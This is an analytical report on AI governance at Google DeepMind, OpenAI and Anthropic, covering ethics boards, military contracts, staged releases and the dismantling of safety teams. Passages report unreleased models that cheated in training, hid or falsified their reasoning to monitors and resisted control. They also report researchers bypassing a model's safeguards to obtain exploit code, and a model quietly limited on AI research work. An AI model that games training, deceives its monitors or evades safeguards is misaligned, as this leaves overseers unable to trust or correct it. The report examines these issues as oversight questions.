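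His wider argument is stronger. A council that represents the public will include people whose opinions offend many Google employees, and those employees will have to tolerate them if they want the public to have a voice. The petitioners replied that AI already did the most harm to people who faced discrimination, and that Google should not ask an opponent of their rights to help protect them. Google might have resolved this dispute if it had decided how to choose members before announcing their names. The residents' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had no experts, but it had a definite question and a city council that could act on the answer. Google's council had neither, so in the short time it existed it produced almost nothing except an argument about its membership.

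### DeepMind asks to leave

The council's failure also damaged a more ambitious plan. DeepMind's leaders wanted to turn DeepMind into what Suleyman calls a "global interest company". It would have been a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form that has no shareholders and is common among charities. Its charter would have set out an ethics and safety mission and required its directors to consider everyone with a stake in their decisions. It could have spent much of its income on scientific and social projects. According to a Wall Street Journal report that TechYes describes, the founders reasoned that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build.

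At the end of April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that Google had ended years of talks over DeepMind's autonomy without granting it, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead, according to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*. Whatever became of the 2014 agreement, this arrangement fell far short of a board that could keep an AGI out of Google's control.

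Suleyman says Alphabet, Google's parent company, "got cold feet" after watching the council fall apart. That probably played a part, but the talks lasted another two years, and Google had a plainer reason to refuse: agreeing would have meant giving up control of a laboratory it had paid for and that was becoming more valuable. Suleyman makes a similar point about outside oversight in general, saying "power doesn't want that".

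Hassabis came to distrust governance boards altogether. Turner quotes him as saying that one "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch", and reports that he now puts more faith in mutual trust and in taking part in Google's decisions himself. What later happened with OpenAI's board gave his view some support. But it is hard to dismiss Turner's reply that an executive involved in those decisions faces the same pressure as a board member, and also has shares in the company, friends among its managers and a reputation tied to its success.

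### The ethics team and the paper

Google also paid researchers to study the harm its technology might do. In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led its Ethical AI team, and Gebru was working on a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned that ever larger language models used a lot of energy, absorbed prejudices from their training text and could mislead readers with fluent nonsense. Google was building such models and already used one in its search engine.

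In November, after the authors had submitted the paper to a conference, a manager told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. Gebru asked who had reviewed it and what they had said, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says that Google fired her.

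Dean told staff that the paper was submitted too late for adequate internal review and left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of the Ethical AI team responded that Google often approved papers at short notice, and thousands of employees and academics signed a protest. Pichai apologised that events had led some staff to doubt their place at Google, but he did not reverse the decision.

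Dean may have been right that the paper had gaps, but finding them is the job of conference reviewers, who do not work for a company whose products the paper criticises. Google let its ethics researchers choose an awkward subject, but its managers controlled what they could publish. In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company; she had been searching her emails for evidence about Gebru's treatment. That May, Google announced plans to double its AI ethics team, according to Slashdot. A larger team could study more problems, but it would be no more independent if the same managers approved its papers.

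### How the weapons exclusion ended

GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* reports that by May 2024 some 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, had signed a letter urging the company to drop its military contracts. In February 2025, Google removed the weapons and surveillance exclusions from its 2018 list, nearly seven years after adopting them.

Hassabis co-wrote the post that announced the change. It argued that democracies should lead the development of AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together in areas including national security. Instead of ruling out certain uses, Google would weigh each case and go ahead where the likely benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The 2018 principles had included a similar test, but only for uses they did not rule out. When employees complained, Hassabis insisted that the principles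 had not changed.

Turner, then a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought this was plainly untrue. He argues that a principle has to commit a company in advance, so that it cannot talk itself into an exception when an attractive case comes along. A company that promises only to decide later, he says, can never be caught breaking its promise. He also argues that Google does not have to choose between helping democracies and refusing to build weapons, because it could supply an army while excluding particular uses. His proposal would have allowed missile defence but forbidden systems from choosing human targets without human control.

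The new policy was tested in January 2026, when the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Google's senior managers assured Turner through March that they would not sign such a deal, but news broke in late April that they had. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms, according to Fortune (2026).

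Under the agreement, the Pentagon may use Gemini, Google's main AI model, on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports that the contract bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but also that Google cannot "control or veto" lawful uses. Turner points out that the contract says only that the model "should not" serve these purposes, wording he considers unenforceable. Even firmer wording would have been hard to enforce, because Google cannot monitor what happens on a classified network. This also undermines the test Google adopted in 2025, because the company cannot weigh the benefits and harms of uses it doesn't know about.

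The money alone does not explain the decision. IBTimes UK cites a report that such deals were worth up to $200 million each, which is very little for Google. But the government could hurt the company in other ways. Turner had warned managers about Google's large share of government contracts and its exposure to antitrust law. A written exclusion might have helped managers refuse, because they could have pointed to a rule that predated the demand.

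### Why the protests of 2018 and 2026 ended differently

Employees tried again, and more than 600 signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. About 250 signed a petition Turner organised, addressed to Dean, by then Google's chief scientist and one of the leaders of Gemini. Turner doubted that Pichai would care if a hundred ordinary engineers resigned, but thought he might listen to one person Google could not replace. Dean publicly backed Anthropic in a court brief. This made some Pentagon officials wary, because they remembered that Google had abandoned Maven and feared it would pull out again, according to New York Times reporting that Turner quotes. The 2018 protest was therefore still affecting negotiations eight years later, although it did not stop the deal.

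Turner also wrote a 25-page alternative. The chief scientist would appoint a seven-member review body, with two members from Google's cloud business, which sells to the Pentagon. The body could delay a contract for up to ten days but not veto it. If Pichai overruled the body, every employee working on AI would learn of the decision in an annual report. Hassabis sent the proposal to two senior policy staff, but Turner had received no assessment by the time Google signed.

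He left, and so did René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, whose resignation letter was titled "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass", according to TechRadar. Dean left in August to found a company in which Google will invest. Turner welcomed the move as consistent with the 2018 pledge but acknowledged that no public information connects it to the Pentagon deal.

Turner is a participant with a grievance. He infers from the contract's weakness that Dean did not act, but the contract is poor evidence of what was said in private. Against his own case, Turner also reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an internal ethics review. Google's reviewers can therefore sometimes stop a project when its purpose is obvious, but the Pentagon agreement was not for a particular weapon they could object to.

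### Who can stop a release now

Google DeepMind's main policy for the models themselves is its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024 and last updated in April 2026. The Framework sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards, for example by giving substantial help to someone planning a biological attack. Staff test models for early signs that they are approaching a level. If a model reaches one, the company must prepare safeguards and a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable, which an internal body reviews before release.

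In the February 2025 version, Google named three bodies that might do this: an AGI Safety Council led by Legg, a Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council in Google's trust and safety department. All three consist of insiders, who know the models well but work for the executives waiting to launch them. The Future of Life Institute published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. The reviewers could not tell which of Google's internal bodies, if any, could halt a release independently of executive leadership, and they found no provision for an internal or external audit of the Framework.

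The original Framework included a form of pause commitment. If a model neared a dangerous level before safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause further development or release, or take other steps to keep the model from reaching that level without safeguards. One of the institute's reviewers judged that later versions had "effectively voided" this commitment. Restoring the wording would be easier for the company than deciding who could invoke it when Pichai wanted to launch.

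The Pentagon deal also shows that the Framework's safeguards may not operate everywhere customers run the model. One safeguard is to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, for signs of deception. Turner expects that nobody with the right training will read it on an isolated military network unless the military develops that expertise itself. An internal council could therefore approve a release by relying on a safeguard that is missing once a customer runs the model.

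Commercial pressure on the people making these decisions has grown. In August 2026 Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and Google was struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). A reviewer who wanted another month of tests would probably have had a harder time getting it.

Hassabis has returned to the idea of an outside check, this time one that Google could not dissolve. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that in July he called for an American watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the dangers grew. Three weeks later he gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind to become its chairman. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Pichai and told staff they had to work with "absolute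 intention and velocity".

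## Holding back a model: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos in 2026

A developer that thinks a finished model is too dangerous to publish can release a weaker version first, or give a few chosen users the full one, and widen access as it learns more. This is usually called staged release. OpenAI tried it in 2019 with GPT-2, a program that wrote convincing prose, and Anthropic tried it in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding ways into other people's computers. Some of the same people took part in both decisions. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark signed OpenAI's announcement and later helped found Anthropic.

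### Nine months with GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given an opening line, the model could continue for a page or more, although it usually took a few attempts to get a good sample, and some failed samples described impossible things, such as fires burning under water. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would withhold the full model because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce abuse and spam in bulk. It released a version 8% of the size instead.

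Publishing the model meant giving away its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model or retrain it for another purpose without the developer knowing, and the developer can never take them back. OpenAI published four sizes of the model over nine months, ending with the full release, which Synced (2019) dates to 5 November. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI settled on this plan only in May, when it began to speak of a "staged release".

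| Parameters | Released in 2019 | What OpenAI knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | The full model wrote fluently, and OpenAI had a list of possible abuses |
| 355 million | May | Many other groups could already build something similar |
| 774 million | August | Readers found the articles nearly as credible as real news; several groups had copied the model |
| 1.5 billion | November | Readers found it only slightly more convincing than the previous size; there was no strong evidence of misuse |

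Between releases, OpenAI let four research groups study unreleased versions of the model. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed articles written by the model and selected by a person, as a propagandist would select them. In one group of readers, 72% judged these articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained the model on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism, and got it to produce propaganda for each. The University of Oregon looked for bias in the model's output, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how easily software could detect text the model had written.

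OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but considered this too low for anyone to rely on alone. People write most text, so even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose, hypothetically, that a machine wrote 100 out of 10,000 articles, and that a detector catches 95% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would correctly flag 95 articles and wrongly flag 495 written by people. OpenAI estimated that a useful detector would have to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

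The Cornell team also asked people to rate the credibility of text from each size of the model. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small final gain as a reason to release the full model, since doing so would add little to what people could already download. That reasoning is sensible for a single decision, but a developer that repeats it over many models can approve a long series of small steps without ever judging their combined effect, much as NASA's engineers did with the shuttle's damaged seals.

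### Caution or advertising

Some researchers thought OpenAI was mostly seeking publicity. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "all the fanfare". Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that it was worth setting a precedent before more powerful models arrived.

OpenAI gained from the attention, and its explanation for the delay ended with a note that the company was hiring. The delay also did little to stop others from building similar models. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. Others had released bigger models before OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in November.

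But OpenAI had said from the start that others could copy the work. It hoped only to limit how many groups had such a model at first, and to give everyone else time to discuss what to do. It had some success. Etzioni's own institute, working with the University of Washington, withheld the large versions of a similar model, and so did Hugging Face, a company that shares AI models and tools. OpenAI also did nine months of extra work and let outsiders publish findings that made its model look worse, though it could have stopped in February if it had wanted only publicity.

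### OpenAI changes its account

OpenAI later adopted iterative deployment as its standard method. The company releases a system, watches how people use and abuse it, improves the safeguards, and applies the lessons to the next, stronger one. In a staged release, a developer gathers evidence before widening access, whereas much of the evidence in iterative deployment comes from the release itself. The argument for this is that millions of users will find abuses that no internal team would think of, and that it is better to find them in a weak model than in a strong one.

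In a March 2025 statement on its approach to safety, OpenAI treated GPT-2 as a case of excess caution. The company wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, which it could prepare for only by handling weak systems far more carefully than they seemed to require, as it did with GPT-2. It now expected AI to improve more continuously, so that it could learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

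Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and left OpenAI in 2024, objected publicly. He pointed out that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, an approach the company later called iterative deployment. He said this did not depend on expecting a sudden leap. He accepted that releasing everything at once would probably have been fine, but nobody could have known that beforehand. He worried more about the future, because OpenAI seemed to him to be setting up a burden of proof under which it would dismiss concerns as alarmist and keep releasing unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this a "very dangerous mentality" for advanced AI.

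The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI said it feared ordinary harms such as fake news and phishing, and it made no argument about sudden leaps. The company has some grounds for calling the episode a rehearsal, because at the time it described the release as an "experiment" and a test case for the developers of more powerful models. But a rehearsal can be worthwhile, and the evidence that makes the caution look excessive, above all the lack of known misuse, came from the months of waiting and study.

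His point about proof recalls the position of Thiokol's engineers on the evening before the Challenger launch, and it matters more as models improve. Learning from releases also works only if the early mistakes are small enough to recover from. We could probably recover from a large amount of bad prose, but we might not be able to recover from a model that helps a stranger shut down a hospital's computers.

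### A model for fifty organisations

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. In the preceding weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers do not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model could do this because it was very good at understanding and changing complicated software, not because Anthropic had built it as a specialised hacking tool. The same skill can be used to repair a program or to break into it.

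Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides the company itself, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The launch partners were to use the model for defensive work, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry. It also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, thought the trade-off was reasonable.

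These users sent requests to the model over the internet, through Anthropic or a large cloud company, rather than downloading it as people had with GPT-2. Anthropic could therefore change the safeguards or withdraw access later.

By the start of June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the slow part of the work was now checking and repairing them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. The restriction could therefore only give the partners a head start, and its value depended on how fast they could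 repair their software.

### The public version

Anthropic had always said that it hoped to offer these abilities to everyone once it could reliably prevent misuse. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet built good enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that had. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had gone from calling existing safeguards insufficient to selling a public version.

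Anthropic also launched Mythos 5 that day for its Glasswing partners. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check for dangerous use of Fable 5. If they detect a request about hacking, or about most topics in biology and chemistry, an older and weaker model answers instead and Anthropic tells the user. The classifiers also check for attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the classifiers.

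The company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests. An attacker who gets past them will usually gain something of little use, such as help with a routine bug, and will need a much better trick to reach the dangerous abilities. Before the launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours searching for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that unlocks a range of harmful behaviour, and did not find one. The British government's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic wrote that it was probably impossible to rule such methods out, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time. It also began keeping all business customers' traffic on these models for 30 days to investigate attacks.

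It is hard to say whether the safeguards changed much in the week between the two announcements. Anthropic had been working on them for months and had doubled the staff on the problem in the month before launch, so the text of 2 June may have been out of date. But Anthropic set the condition for release and also decided that the condition had been met. Anyone who had believed the first announcement had no way to check what had happened since.

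Public release did quickly expose one bad decision. Anthropic had also made Fable 5 less helpful with some research on building AI, without telling users when this happened. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the policy analyst Dean Ball called the practice "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon promised to notify users in these cases too.

### Nineteen days without access

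On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The government used its powers over exports and cited national security. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Officials had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing partner. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would comply but disagreed. It argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, hardly any developer could release a new model. It later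 tested other models and found that all of them, including its own small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

OpenAI made the same kind of comparison in November 2019, between what a model adds and what people can already get elsewhere. It is a fair test of a single bypass, and according to Anthropic's evidence, this bypass added nothing. The comparison is weaker as a general rule, because every developer could then justify a release by pointing to its least careful rival.

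Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the dispute ended. The company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. Government testers examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards for testing before a broad release.

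It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating bypasses. The draft scores how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. If such a scale had existed in June, the company and the government could have used the same criteria, even if they still disagreed.

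The episode shows that a government can stop a release that a company wants to continue, which none of Google's internal councils has clearly had the power to do. But the way the government did it is a poor model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the letter to Anthropic did not explain the security concern in any detail and that the government did not publish the order. Almost everything the public knows about the evidence therefore comes from the company under investigation. The government was also already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in March. Anthropic says officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a transparent process grounded in technical facts. That seems right, and such a process would also have protected the government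 from the suspicion that it was retaliating against Anthropic.

### Models that never leave the building

By November the debate had moved on to whether some models should be released at all. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her about models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, that cheated to score better in training, and that sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or gave them a false version of it. Some staff thought researchers could fix these problems. Others wanted to stop training new models, and several feared that executives would put profit first.

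Her sources are anonymous, and two dozen people cannot show how common these views are in companies with thousands of staff. But neither company, in the replies she reports, disputed that the debate was taking place. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic's said the hardest safety work was still ahead.

One proposal is for companies to keep their best models internal and sell only products or results that come from them. Outsiders already see some results without access to the model that produced them. For instance, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

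In December the two companies withheld details of a discovery as well as the models they had used to make it. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, they announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected methods or explain how they had found the flaws. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that newer American encryption standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

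### The case against withholding

A company that keeps a powerful model to itself, or chooses who else may use it, gains power over everyone without it. In June, when Anthropic had given or promised access to about 200 organisations, it wrote that hundreds of thousands would probably need the best available tools to defend themselves. The early partners included some of the richest companies in the world. A small hospital had to wait if none of them maintained its software. The advantage also extends beyond security. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had made parts of the company's own drug design work about ten times faster, while most biology requests from Fable 5 users were diverted to a weaker model. A company that stopped releasing its best models could keep gains like that for itself and its chosen partners.

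Withholding a model also removes people who might notice mistakes, leaving none outside the company if only employees use it. Users found out about the hidden limits on AI research within days, and Amazon's researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The cryptography findings are even harder to examine. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) argues that knowledge of where the internet's protection fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. It also describes two government notices issued on the same day, one calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information and the other finding no immediate and widespread threat. The notices may be compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but outsiders cannot test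 either claim.

There is a good argument for withholding the method in the cryptography case. Publishing it would help attackers at once, whereas the people who run vulnerable systems don't need it, because they can switch to standards that already exist. By contrast, researchers who wanted to detect GPT-2's text needed the model or its output to practise on, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for releasing the full version. Secrecy therefore hinders defenders less when a remedy is ready, although they still have to take the companies' word for how urgently it is needed.

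The general defence of holding a model back is that releasing too early is the worse mistake. A company that withholds a model for too long can still release it later, but one that releases too early may not be able to undo the harm. A head start also has value even if rivals catch up, as the 10,000 flaws suggest, provided that people repair them. Developers can also give outsiders access to a model without releasing it to the public. OpenAI gave GPT-2 to universities that published what they found, and Anthropic let a British government institute attack the safeguards on Fable 5. This defence is convincing only when the outsiders can publish unfavourable findings and the restriction has a stated end. A permanent policy of keeping models internal would meet neither condition unless someone other than the developer insisted on it.

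Withholding a model from release does not address the risks of internal deployment, the developer's use of the model inside the company. Staff can give an unreleased model access to their code and computers, thieves can try to steal it, and it can misbehave before any customer has seen it. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson agreed, telling her that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Anthropic had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. A delay at that stage can protect against theft and internal accidents that could happen before the company decides whether to release the model.

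## OpenAI's board and safety teams, 2023 to 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has the final say on most releases. In 2023 a nonprofit board had the power to dismiss him, and it did so that November. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

### Who can stop a release

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take money from investors such as Microsoft. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) explains that most of the nonprofit's directors had no financial stake in the company and that their main legal duty was to ensure safe AGI. They could hire and fire the chief executive, and they could declare that OpenAI had achieved AGI, after which Microsoft would have no further right to use its technology.

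OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles from 2018, promises that if another developer comes closer to building AGI safely, OpenAI will stop competing and help. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, made this clause his main safety demand during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft could veto a merger between OpenAI and such a developer. This account comes from Amodei's own notes, and he now runs a rival company. If it is accurate, an investor could block the clause before OpenAI had ever tried to use it.

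Decisions about particular models follow a separate policy, which OpenAI first published in December 2023. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model that reaches the "High" level of an ability needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. OpenAI began rewriting the policy in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

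A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the tests and safeguards for each release the policy covers. It can recommend going ahead, ask for more tests or find the safeguards inadequate, but under the policy it cannot "filibuster", or hold up a decision. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints its members for one-year terms and makes the final decision, with or without the group's participation.

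OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, made up of board members, oversees the executives. Roth's *OpenAI has a new safety team* reports that Altman led the committee when OpenAI formed it in May 2024, and that it made recommendations. For about four months, Altman both made the final decisions and led the committee that oversaw them. The Verge Today reports that he left the committee in September 2024, when OpenAI made it independent and gave it the power to delay launches.

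| Layer | Its role | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | States the mission and principles | No, it depends on the board to apply it |
| Safety Advisory Group | Reviews evidence and recommends | No, it only advises |
| Chief executive or designee | Makes the final decision | Yes |
| Safety and Security Committee | Reviews decisions and demands reports | Yes, though it could only advise at first |
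| Nonprofit board | Can reverse decisions and remove the company's directors | Yes |

Under the published procedure, the executives decide on a launch without needing the committee's consent, and the directors can then review and reverse the decision. The committee therefore has to spot a problem in time, mostly from information that the executives supply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union, refers readers to the same procedure. Employees have the right to ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with some exceptions for sensitive material, so an executive who overrules the group knows that colleagues may find out.

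### Five days in November

On 17 November 2023 the board announced that it had dismissed Altman because he had not been consistently candid with it, which had hindered its work, but it gave no examples. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had compiled memos about Altman's conduct. Tech Brew reports that one opened with a list of Altman's alleged habits, starting with "Lying". The directors believed that Altman had misrepresented facts and deceived them about safety procedures. The newsletter Obsolete reports that Altman had also tried to remove another director, Helen Toner, over an academic paper that he thought too critical of OpenAI's commitment to safety.

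If the allegations were true, the directors had good reason to act even though no dangerous model was about to launch. A board gets most of its information about a company from its executives, so it can't oversee them if they mislead it.

More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind. Employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board, but it offered to hire Altman and any employee who followed him. Other investors also pressed for his return. By 22 November the company had agreed to take Altman back, and Sutskever, Toner and a third director, Tasha McCauley, left the board.

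Nobody seriously disputed the board's right to dismiss Sam Altman. But most of OpenAI's value lay in its employees, who could leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. The directors had not prepared the staff for the decision or shown them the evidence, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details. Obsolete reports a conversation with at least one person who signed the employees' letter and changed their mind after learning more.

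Employees had reason to object when the board removed their chief executive without a proper explanation, so the letter was not simply a victory of money over safety. Miles Brundage, who had spent years working on safety policy at OpenAI, was among the first to sign. The board's power was also very blunt. Staff had to accept a new leader and an uncertain future, which is harder than accepting a month's delay to one model. The board might have had more support for the dismissal if it had already delayed a few launches and explained why.

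OpenAI then hired a law firm to investigate. The company's March 2024 summary said that the old board removed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Outsiders cannot check that conclusion against the evidence because the investigation produced no written report, according to Tech Brew. After the Challenger disaster, NASA's engineers could read a public account of what went wrong, including testimony from the people who had been overruled.

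### A promise of computing power

Four months before the dismissal, OpenAI launched a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power. The promise was a good test of priorities, because computing is OpenAI's main expense and safety researchers compete for it with the people who build products.

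Leike resigned in May 2024, shortly after Sutskever, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his researchers had been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune later reported that the team never received its 20%. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported that the team received 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

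The 20% and 1–2% figures may not be shares of the same total. OpenAI's announcement promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it had secured 100 units by then. The team's share would be 20 units, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly. If the company grew quickly and used 300 units the next year, those 5 units would be 1.7% of the total. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise as worded while the team's share of its total computing power fell far below 20%.

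Leike's complaint and the old hardware still suggest that the shortage was real. OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing what the team received each year. It had set no yearly amounts and given nobody outside the company a way to check, so when the computers didn't arrive, the team's leaders could only keep asking or leave.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained in August 2024. He thought those who left were individually giving up. This is one former employee's count, and some of the Superalignment researchers who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. But silence from others who left is poor evidence that they were content, since until May 2024 OpenAI required departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage the company or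 risk losing their shares.

Salib doubts that OpenAI had changed its mind about the danger, because it had set up the team only ten months earlier and its chief scientist was still worried. Several prominent AI researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, think fears of AI threatening humanity are overblown, and if they are right, closing the team was sensible. OpenAI could not easily use that defence, because Altman had signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

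### Four teams and where their work went

OpenAI set up specialised teams in 2023, partly to replace a single trust and safety division whose head had left. Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) lists three teams: Safety Systems for the safe release of current models, Superalignment for future ones, and Preparedness for assessing the dangers of its most advanced models. OpenAI later added AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. By August 2026 it had closed three of its specialised teams and reorganised a fourth.

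| Team | What it did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Studied how to control AI more capable than people | Dissolved in May 2024; some staff moved to other teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advised on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Disbanded in October 2024; staff spread across other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Promoted the mission of AGI that benefits everyone | Disbanded in early 2026; its seven staff moved elsewhere |
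| Preparedness | Assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm | Reorganised in July 2026; OpenAI denies disbanding it |

OpenAI's usual explanation is that the work continues elsewhere in the company. That work can sometimes be traced for a while. When Brundage left in October 2024 and AGI Readiness closed, its economists went to OpenAI's chief economist, and some projects went to Joshua Achiam's new Mission Alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that this team closed too and that Achiam became "chief futurist". Any project that moved from Brundage's team to Achiam's therefore had its team closed twice in about sixteen months. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the reassignments. By August, Achiam had left.

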